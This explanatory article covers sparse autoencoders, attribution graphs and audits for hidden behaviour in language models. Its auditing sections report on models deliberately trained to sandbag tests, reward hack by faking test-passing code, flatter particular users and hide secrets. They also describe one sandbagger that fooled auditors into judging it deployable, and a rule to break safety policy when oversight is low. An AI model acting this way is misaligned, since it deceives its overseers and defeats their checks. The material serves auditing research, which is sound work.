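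Steering tests how the feature affects the output. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of raising the value of a "cats" feature, running the decoder, and replacing the original activation with the result. Because the reconstruction is never perfect, this also introduces changes unrelated to the feature. If the toy activation is (3.8, 3.4), only the third feature passes the threshold, with a value of 5, and the decoder returns (3, 4). Replacing the activation would therefore alter the next layer's input even if the user changed no features.

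Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe a way to avoid this, which is to add only the change in the decoder's output:

h′ = h + W_dec (f′ − f)

Doubling the third feature from 5 to 10 then adds (3, 4) to the activation, giving (6.8, 7.4), and leaves the part that the SAE failed to capture unchanged. As with any steering, the result may still be a vector that the model never produces by itself.

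### Automatic labels

Nobody could label millions of features by hand, so language models write most of the labels. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* describes a method in which the labelling model receives the 24 tokens around each of the feature's strongest activations, the most active token, and the ten tokens that the feature promotes, and must identify what they have in common. Sometimes it visibly fails. For example, one label stored on Neuronpedia consists of the labelling model's unfinished notes, starting with "The pattern:" and a list of tokens such as "Lookout", "locked" and "time".

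More often, a bad label reads well, so researchers score labels by testing whether they can be used to predict when the feature will be active. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a label from up to 15 texts. A separate copy of the model received the label and 100 new texts, and predicted which texts activated the feature. Fifty activated it at various strengths, and the other 50 were random texts that did not. The label's score was the share of correct predictions.

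The silent texts matter because a label that is too broad will fit every text on which the feature is active. If a feature responds only to the word "fast" in the sense of "quick", the label "words about speed" fits all 50 active texts. Random silent texts don't expose the mistake either, since few of them mention speed. If two of the 50 silent texts do, the label is still right about the other 48 and scores 98% across all 100 texts.

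A harder test uses texts that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature, such as sentences with "rapid", "slowly" or "a three-day fast". If the label wrongly implies that the feature activates on 40 of 50 such texts, its score falls to 60%. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label based only on selected activating texts as weak evidence, a label that works on new positive and negative texts as moderate evidence, and one that also works on these near misses as stronger evidence. They also recommend checking whether the same label would fit unrelated features. A label like "punctuation in formal text" might correctly describe hundreds of features.

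### Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAE features from two layers show what the model represents at each point, but not how it got from one to the other. Much of that work happens in the MLP layers, whose neurons are hard to interpret. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its own input, it reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the output:

loss = |MLP(x) − x̂|² + sparsity penalty

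Each feature in a transcoder is a computational step that reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones, so one feature can replace a chain of similar features.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library, circuit-tracer, that uses transcoders to draw attribution graphs for open-weight models. Neuronpedia runs it for visitors. For one prompt, the procedure is:

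1. Run the model and record which transcoder features are active at each token.
2. Subtract the transcoders' output from the real output of each MLP layer, and keep the difference as an "error node". With the errors added back, the substitute gives exactly the same answer as the model on this prompt.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps at their recorded values. What a feature receives is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error nodes.
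4. Calculate each contribution with one backward pass per feature. By default the software starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability.
5. Prune the graph, which would otherwise have thousands of nodes.
6. Change the features that seem important and run the model again.

Suppose feature B reads the direction (0.5, 1). Earlier in the model, feature A added (4, 0) to the residual stream, an input token added (0, 1), and an error node added (2, 0). Ignoring rescaling, A contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to B, the token contributes 1, and the error node contributes 1. Half of B's input therefore comes from A, and a quarter comes from the error node and has no known interpretation.

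These sums are exact, unlike the estimates of attribution patching, because step 3 has removed the nonlinearities. But they are exact only for the substitute with its attention frozen, and the real model may respond differently when a feature changes.

Pruning ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for a set share of the total influence, 80% by default in the *circuit-tracer* package. If five nodes account for 50%, 25%, 10%, 10% and 5%, the software keeps three. A lower setting gives a smaller graph but hides more of the computation.

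### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode (Neuronpedia's parent organisation) and three other groups, describe a graph for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The model can reach the answer, Austin, in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. It could also have learned to link Dallas and Austin directly, since the two names often occur together.

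In the graph, active features for Texas feed into features that raise the logit of "Austin", while other paths run directly from Dallas to Austin. A probe could also have found Texas in the activations, but it would not have revealed the direct paths because nobody was looking for them.

A user can test this reading by pinning the Texas features on Neuronpedia and changing their values. Switching them off should lower the logit of "Austin", though the effect may be only partial because the shortcut remains. Replacing them with the features active for a city in California should move the answer towards "Sacramento". If neither change has any effect, the model probably relies on the shortcut, or the features are mislabelled.

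In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Giuseppe Birardi ran swaps of this kind on two circuits about capitals. He found that features in early layers carried over from one state to another, while late features that promote a particular word were specific to that word. His method also groups features automatically by measuring how they respond to prompts in which one concept varies.

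The simplified graphs had an average replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness score of 0.83. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the input tokens to the answer without passing through an error node. Completeness gives partial credit for paths that are only partly explained. So even for this well-studied kind of question, close to half of the influence passed through error nodes, which the graph does not explain.

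### What the graphs leave out

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves one of the most important parts of a transformer unexplained. In the Mary and John task, an attribution graph would show information arriving from "Mary" but not why certain heads attended to "Mary" instead of "John", which was the interesting question. OpenMOSS has developed an extension that adds interpretable nodes for attention, and Neuronpedia can draw such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, according to its page *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

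Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases a graph has too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. A more accurate transcoder should reduce the error, but it doesn't always produce a better graph. In their tests on GPT-2, adding a direct linear connection from a transcoder's input to its output lowered the reconstruction error without significantly improving the replacement score. McDougall and colleagues had more success with the same change on Gemma 3.

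Each graph also covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model computed 57 + 39 but not how it adds in general. This limitation matters for addition because other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show what look like entries in a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that sparse training "shatters" shapes like this helix because it rewards preserving information but not the geometry that connects the numbers.

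Goodfire found a similar pattern in GPT-2 with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. One feature was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with this task. Comparing graphs for many starting years could show whether a general mechanism produces these features, but a user would have to do much of the comparison by hand.

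### Public dictionaries and the cost of a new one

An SAE or transcoder (a "dictionary") works only with the model and layer it was trained for, so the choice of model often depends on which dictionaries are available. The largest public collection is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 64 million Gemma Scope 2 features on Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* covers several of the dictionaries for other models.

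| Model | Public SAEs | Public transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Three points in every layer | Every layer; cross-layer for 270M and 1B |
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base model; seven layers of the chat model | None found |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None found | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | One layer, from Goodfire | None found |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Seven layers of the chat model | None found |
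| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | None found | Per-layer |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | Cross-layer |

Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs with about 16,000 and about 262,000 features for every layer. For four layers of each model, it also has SAEs with about 65,000 features and, for the residual stream only, about a million. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends looking for features related to a behaviour in residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time.

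Training an SAE for one layer of a small model is affordable. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train on 500 million tokens, so training 26 SAEs, one for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, would take about 312 GPU-hours. SAELens, a free library from Decode, can be used for the training. The researcher then has to collect activating texts and pay for a language model to label tens of thousands of features per layer. For very large models, processing the text and storing the activations add to the cost. Goodfire stored 33 TB for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking.

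Cross-layer transcoders take much more compute to train than single-layer dictionaries, because each layer needs a decoder for itself and for every later layer. For 26 layers, that makes 351 decoders instead of 26. McDougall and colleagues saved time by starting from single-layer dictionaries that were already trained.

Standard SAE training needs the model's activations but not its gradients, so hosted access would be enough in principle, but the host would have to supply activations for hundreds of millions of tokens. Computing attribution graphs requires the weights, or a host like Neuronpedia that does the calculation.

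### Are sparse autoencoders useful?

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs in practical tasks. Korznikov and colleagues cite these alongside AxBench, a comparison of steering methods subtitled "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". McDougall and colleagues, from the DeepMind team, write that they became less excited over the year about research into new SAE designs. They still released Gemma Scope 2, and hope that others will use it to trace circuits and debug strange behaviour.

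The case against SAEs is clearest when a researcher already knows what to look for. To detect malicious requests, for example, a probe can use the whole activation and labelled examples, while an SAE feature matches the concept only by chance. Some studies have found that classifiers built on SAE features outperform those built on ordinary activations, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the result depends on how strong the ordinary classifier is. One study that favoured SAE features compared them with a baseline that used only the last token's activation. In another, the apparent advantage shrank once the researchers let the ordinary probe use attention to combine tokens.

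Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Adding the difference between average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two used different layers, which may explain part of the gap, but someone who only wants to control the model has little reason to start with an SAE.

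A more basic objection is that the usual tests barely distinguish a good SAE from a poor one. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

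This is a serious problem for anyone who cites a high label score as proof that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. It is weaker evidence that SAEs learn nothing, because the directions could still change a good deal during training. They needed a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with their starting values, which left room for a similarity of up to 0.6 with another, meaningful direction. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. SAEs with fixed random directions did clearly worse at editing facts (0.57 to 0.62) and explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a normal SAE. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

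**Missing features.** They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common. The best design, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, recovered 43%. Real activations may differ from this artificial data, but the result is worrying for safety work because a dangerous behaviour may well involve a concept that rarely appears in ordinary text.

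**Split features.** A larger SAE often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones. Lindsey and colleagues may have seen this when models looked for a rhyme for "bent". The graph showed separate features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es". The researchers could not tell whether the model combines such rough rules or the transcoder had split a single feature.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has one feature for European countries and another for France. On a text about France, both should be active, which incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the "France" feature's output also includes the European direction, the SAE can leave the broader feature inactive and reduce the penalty to λ. The "European countries" feature then responds to Germany and Spain but not to France, and someone using it as a detector would miss France without knowing why. An inactive feature is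 therefore poor evidence that the model isn't representing the concept.

Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training to reduce absorption, nesting dictionaries so that a small set of broad features has to work without the narrow ones. But Matryoshka SAEs were among the three designs that recovered few directions in the artificial data. Other designs do much better when their assumptions are right. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite one that recovered 100% of the directions in an artificial test when its settings covered how often each direction occurred, and 3.9% when they did not. Nobody knows the correct settings for a real model.

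The best argument for SAEs is that they can suggest properties nobody thought to look for. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers traced the features a classifier relied on, had a person pick out those irrelevant to the task, and removed them. The classifier then generalised better. A probe could not have supplied the list of features. To check a suggested property, a researcher can collect examples of it, train an ordinary probe and compare the probe with the SAE feature, without assuming that the SAE found the right direction.

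## Looking for hidden behaviour with and without internal access

An auditor who suspects that a model has an unreported behaviour can start by asking it questions. Internal tools take more time and access, so they are only worth using if they find something that good prompting would miss. Researchers test this on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. They give people or AI agents different tools and see who finds the behaviour. In several of the largest tests, good prompting did at least as well as internal tools. Internal tools did better when the model's answers did not truthfully explain its decisions, or when the auditor could compare the model with an earlier version.

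### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden behaviour, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden objective involving reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The game included no harmless models, so it could not show how often the teams would have raised false alarms.

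Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added harmless models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, and the auditors did much worse. The red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on some tests and three that were harmless. The auditors, called the blue team, had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes. They could not use gradients or train the models.

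The blue team judged only one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for every harmless model, and Cedar, the only model it considered fit to deploy, was sandbagging. Cedar's wrong answers looked like those of a weaker model, so its transcripts contained nothing suspicious.

The team also had a poor idea of how a harmless model behaves. One of the three, Yew, was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The team had the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B as a trusted reference, but it expected a larger model to be more capable, so it became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. Changing the prompt did not help much either, because many prompts, including some unrelated to the test, raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of sandbaggers.

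The probes gave the right signal for Cedar, whose deception scores were higher than the reference model's on many tests, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on this. They had some reason for caution, because one harmless model often used double negatives and repeated the answer options, and both habits set off the probe. The team ran a useful check on the probe for Oak, the other sandbagger. They told the model to underperform, and when its deception score didn't rise, they disregarded that probe.

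In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned a model on one correct answer to a test question and looked for a jump in its score on the whole test. One example should do little for a model that lacks an ability, but it may greatly raise the score of a model that is hiding it. Cedar improved so much that the team raised its estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking test Oak had sandbagged on. Taylor and colleagues later found that the method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

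Some harmless models improved too, one by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. The team ended with two correct judgements out of five. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging rather than detecting it. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do need not decide whether the improvement came from hidden ability or ordinary learning.

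These results come from one blue team and a handful of models, so they don't give reliable success rates. A model that underperforms to further its own goals might also resist training better than these did.

### Secrets that a model won't reveal

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared prompting with internal tools more directly, using a small language model as the auditor. They studied three kinds of model, each trained not to reveal its secret. The first gave hints about a secret word, the second followed a coded instruction in its prompt, and the third answered questions as though it knew whether the user was a man or a woman.

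The most effective method was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. A related method has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. These methods let the auditor correctly guess the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. They worked less well for the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped. Neither method needs activations, but an ordinary chat window isn't enough, because the auditor has to control text that the chat software normally fills in.

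The logit lens and SAEs also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so its activations may not contain it, and a better tool for reading them would not help. Internal tools did better on ordinary requests, where the model had to use the secret to answer.

### AuditBench

Games with human teams are slow, and a team can't replay a game once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which an AI agent does the auditing. The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

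There are four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from documents that describe it and two from example conversations. Within each pair, one model resists confessing more than the other.

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the model and then lists ten guesses. A run counts as a success if any of the ten is right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. These are some of the averages across all models:

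| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's turn, or continuing plain text, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

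The three best tools were all black-box. In each case, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts, and the agent received all the answers together. The same techniques were no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write each prompt itself.

The success rate averaged 58.0% but varied widely between models. Continuing plain text succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, which implies only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The method probably works better on the first two groups because they learned their behaviour from plain text.

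The internal tools were the logit lens, SAEs, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models that were less resistant to confessing, but made almost no difference on the equivalent conversation-trained models. On the more resistant models, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The hardest group was the resistant models trained on conversations, where no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group a future model with hidden behaviour would most resemble.

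SAEs helped most clearly with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when someone brought up specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. When it also had SAEs, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with prefilling and with continuing plain text, both using generated prompts. Internal access was a big improvement over plain chat here, but the agent didn't need it, because prefilling and continuing plain text work without it.

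None of the internal tools helped with another behaviour, in which the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. An auditor would have to think of posing as an Anthropic researcher to notice this. But when the models wrote the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

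All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, which were the blue team's biggest problem in the sandbagging game. Counting ten guesses as one attempt is also generous. In a real audit, someone would have to check all ten without knowing whether any was right.

### From a tool's output to a finding

A tool can produce the right clue and still not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

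Sometimes the agent barely uses the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did. When it could prefill the model's answer, it often used words the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent. Steering models towards honesty made them confess to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. Summaries from Petri, a program that runs test conversations automatically, had a similar effect. After reading them, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

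The third problem is turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results and presenting it as a complete solution. The SAE features included some for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested whether the model's solutions worked.

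A low score on AuditBench may therefore reflect a weakness of the agent rather than the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a relatively small model, and a better agent might have got more from the same SAE features. But it might also have written better prompts, so it's unclear whether internal tools would do better relative to prompting.

### The elicitation confounder

An auditor with an SAE may beat an auditor with only a chat window because the second auditor asked poor questions, even if the model's answers could have revealed everything the activations did. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. In the AI regulation case, internal access improved the result from 1 run to 8, but better prompts led to 15, which weakens the evidence for internal access.

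Zhong and colleagues also put a limit on how much a tool can add. Suppose an auditor wants to predict a model's answer Y to a new input X. The auditor already has a set of earlier questions and answers, D, and the model's own explanation, V, and then receives the output of an internal tool, W. The largest possible gain in accuracy satisfies

gain ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X provide. If W only repeats what the auditor could have worked out from those three, I is zero and so is the gain. If I is 0.02 nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms), the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

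The Pando benchmark controls V by varying whether the model explains itself truthfully. It has 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, each trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule that uses one to four of ten input fields. For example, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models explain their rule truthfully, a third were not trained to explain it, and a third confidently describe a false rule that uses different fields.

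The auditor sees the audited model's answers to ten inputs, plus the output of one tool on the same inputs. One language model works out a rule from this, and another uses the rule to predict the audited model's answers to 90 new inputs. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Information besides the ten answers | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
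| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanation was truthful, reading it was the best method. When it was missing or false, gradients and relevance patching (a refinement of gradients) added about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any of the three conditions.

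The likely reason is that these other tools mostly showed what the input contained, rather than what the model did with it. Zhong and colleagues tested this on rules for buying a car. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, 19% from gradients and only 2% from the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. Like a probe, the logit lens may pick up a car's colour even if the model ignores it.

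The advantage of gradients was also fairly fragile. Zhong and colleagues tried a simple program that searched for short rules consistent with the ten answers and combined their predictions by vote. Without internal access, it was right 77.1% of the time for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false ones, where it was almost as good as relevance patching. The program did have the general form of the rule built in. Still, a better analysis of ordinary answers might have replaced some of what the gradients provided.

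Gradients helped most when the auditor had few answers to work from. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points for models with no explanation or a false one. The lead shrank as the number of examples grew.

In Pando, the auditor cannot choose its questions. A real auditor could change one field at a time and see whether the answer changes, which may be easier than calculating a gradient.

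### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used this approach on behaviours that models had picked up without anyone planting them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program that contained this function:

```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The parameter names are misleading. `randomNum(10, 2)` picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma wrongly said the result was between 2 and 9. After the investigators renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made this mistake in 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the error, while neutral names like "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. This is good evidence that Gemma relied on the names instead of the arithmetic,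 and obtaining it required no access to weights or activations.

The team's system, CHIVE, automates such investigations. It collects 30 answers to each prompt, and a language model picks out behaviour that seems unexpected. An agent then makes about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one. Each investigation costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

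Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test three tools that read activations. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. In some conditions, Claude could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or an SAE up to five times.

None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 cases from Gemma 3 27B, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 depending on the tool and settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions. Small agents tend to misuse their tools, which could explain some of the results on AuditBench but is a less convincing explanation here. Karvonen also led the original work on activation oracles,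 so the negative result includes a tool he helped to build.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions included the causal link only 0.6% of the time. This may be why such tools look better on model organisms. If a model has a secret word, for instance, the word may show up in the activations although it appears nowhere in the conversation, so it stands out. But the cause of Gemma's mistake was already in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

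The study excluded interventions, because editing the prompt would reveal the correct answer and changing the activations could come close to doing so. Its negative result therefore doesn't apply to activation patching or steering. The study also didn't test gradients, which did best in Pando. In all of its cases, the cause can be tested by editing the prompt. Internal tools may be more valuable where no clean edit exists, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model's unspoken awareness of a test changed its behaviour.

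Four published cases in which NLAs helped to explain a behaviour are weak evidence for another defence of these tools, that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. One behaviour was Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers, which the original researchers had traced to half-translated training examples. That cause was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and six of ten by Opus 4.5. Across all four cases, the figure never fell below six in ten. The NLA may still have helped the original researchers choose between possible causes.

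### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Internal tools have done best when auditors could compare a model with its earlier version. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 model organisms that had been fine-tuned on a narrow subject. They ran both versions of each model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

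δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

They then translated δ into tokens and also used it as a steering vector. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "culinary". When this model was steered with δ and given a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking a cake. The web text had nothing to do with baking, so the trace seems to be present whatever text the model is given.

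An agent with these results and five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without internal access did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Internal access gave a far larger advantage here than in AuditBench or Pando.

However, the trace seems to come from the narrowness of the training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. When Minder and colleagues mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower, where 2 means identifying the broad subject. A method that works on a typical model organism may therefore fail on a model that acquired a behaviour during broad training.

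In an earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues, internal tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word because the training data was so narrow. They added unrelated conversations to the data and reran the tests. *AuditBench*'s models are also narrowly fine-tuned, which probably makes them easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerged from broader training. This makes the modest results of internal tools there more discouraging.

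*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that the interpretability of a model organism depends strongly on how researchers trained it. The success of prompting also depends on the organism. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), agents without internal access were more successful with models that mentioned their hidden bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). It's therefore risky to compare the success rates of tools tested in different studies.

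Some real audits involve narrowly fine-tuned models. For example, a company might fine-tune an open-weight model on a small set of its own documents, and an auditor might want to know what the model learned. If the auditor has the weights from before and after fine-tuning, comparing the two models' activations is quick and likely to be informative.

### A practical order for an audit

An auditor with full access to a model could proceed as follows:

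1. Choose a harmless comparison model and decide in advance what would count as a finding. The comparison model should have similar abilities, since Llama 3.1 8B was a misleading guide to what larger models do. Run every later test on both models.
2. Use the model as its real users would, and collect many answers to each prompt. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of answers, there is a 21% chance that it won't appear in 30 answers, but only a 0.6% chance that it won't appear in 100.
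3. Have another language model write a wide range of prompts, including starts of answers, user messages and plain documents for the model to continue. Look for recurring topics as well as confessions. The invented Anthropic employees were not a confession, but they told the agent what to test.
4. When something odd appears, change one part of the prompt at a time and measure how often the behaviour occurs. Keep a record of the edits that had no effect, because they rule out other explanations.
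5. If the question is what the model can do, fine-tune a copy on a correct answer and repeat the test. Do the same with the comparison model to see how much a harmless model improves.
6. If an earlier version is available, compare the activations of the two versions on unrelated text.
7. Use SAEs, activation oracles or NLAs on behaviour that is still unexplained, and gradients to find out which parts of the input matter. Turn each clue into a prediction about a new prompt and test it. If an SAE shows a feature for AI regulation, for example, ask the model about several real bills and about laws in other fields.
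8. If no prompt edit can settle the question, change the activations directly, using random vectors of the same size as a control.

An auditor who records which step led to each finding can estimate how much internal access improved the findings. For a fair estimate, a second auditor should spend the same amount of time on prompting alone.

The order can change with the circumstances. An auditor who knows that a model is a narrow fine-tune should start by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. Someone who can collect only a few answers should try gradients earlier, since gradients helped most in Pando when answers were few. An auditor with only a chat window can still do the first, second and fourth steps, and much of the third.

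## Deciding when weights are needed and how to give access

Most steps in an audit do not require a copy of the weights. A developer could use its own servers to return activations and gradients, steer the model or fine-tune it for an outsider. Companies with closed models have rarely offered this, so people who want to use tools that examine or change a model's internals usually download an open-weight model instead. Whether someone needs the weights depends on both the experiment and how much a developer is willing to run for them.

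### What a host can and cannot replace

A host can support probes, patching and steering without letting anyone copy the model. Fine-tuning used to be a better reason to want the weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an OpenAI fine-tuning service that let users upload 512 MB of data and change a handful of settings, and showed them only a few summary numbers during training. Newer services offer much more. With Tinker, which is run by Thinking Machines, users can choose their own data, loss functions and training loops while the provider keeps the weights, according to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

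Someone who wants to study the weights themselves, for example to compare a matrix before and after fine-tuning, has fewer options. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors write their tests using a mock version of the model and its data, and the developer runs the finished code on the real version. This suits an auditor who already knows which tests to run, but it would be slow for exploratory work, where the auditor chooses each test based on the last result.

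Keeping the weights on a server does not guarantee that they stay secret. Suppose a host lets users set the final residual-stream vector and returns every logit. If a user sets the first number to 1 and all the others to 0, the logits are the first row of the output matrix, apart from some rescaling. The vectors in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 numbers, so repeating this for each number would reveal the whole matrix in 8,192 requests. The same method works for any matrix whose input the user can set and whose output the user can read. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that sharing a small subset of the weights is probably safe, while sharing products of weights and activations may not be.

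Without a copy of the weights, it is hard for researchers to replicate experiments or keep their tests private from the developer. Once a developer retires a model, researchers who don't have its weights can't repeat experiments on it. A developer that hosts the model can also see every test, and could train the model to pass without fixing the underlying problem.

### The case for deeper access

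Casper and colleagues made an early case for access to weights in 2024, when outside auditors of leading models mostly worked with inputs and outputs. They argue that testing this way can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, because nobody can try every input. For example, a thousand neutral answers would not prove that a model never adapts its answers to the user's politics. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adapting to that claim.

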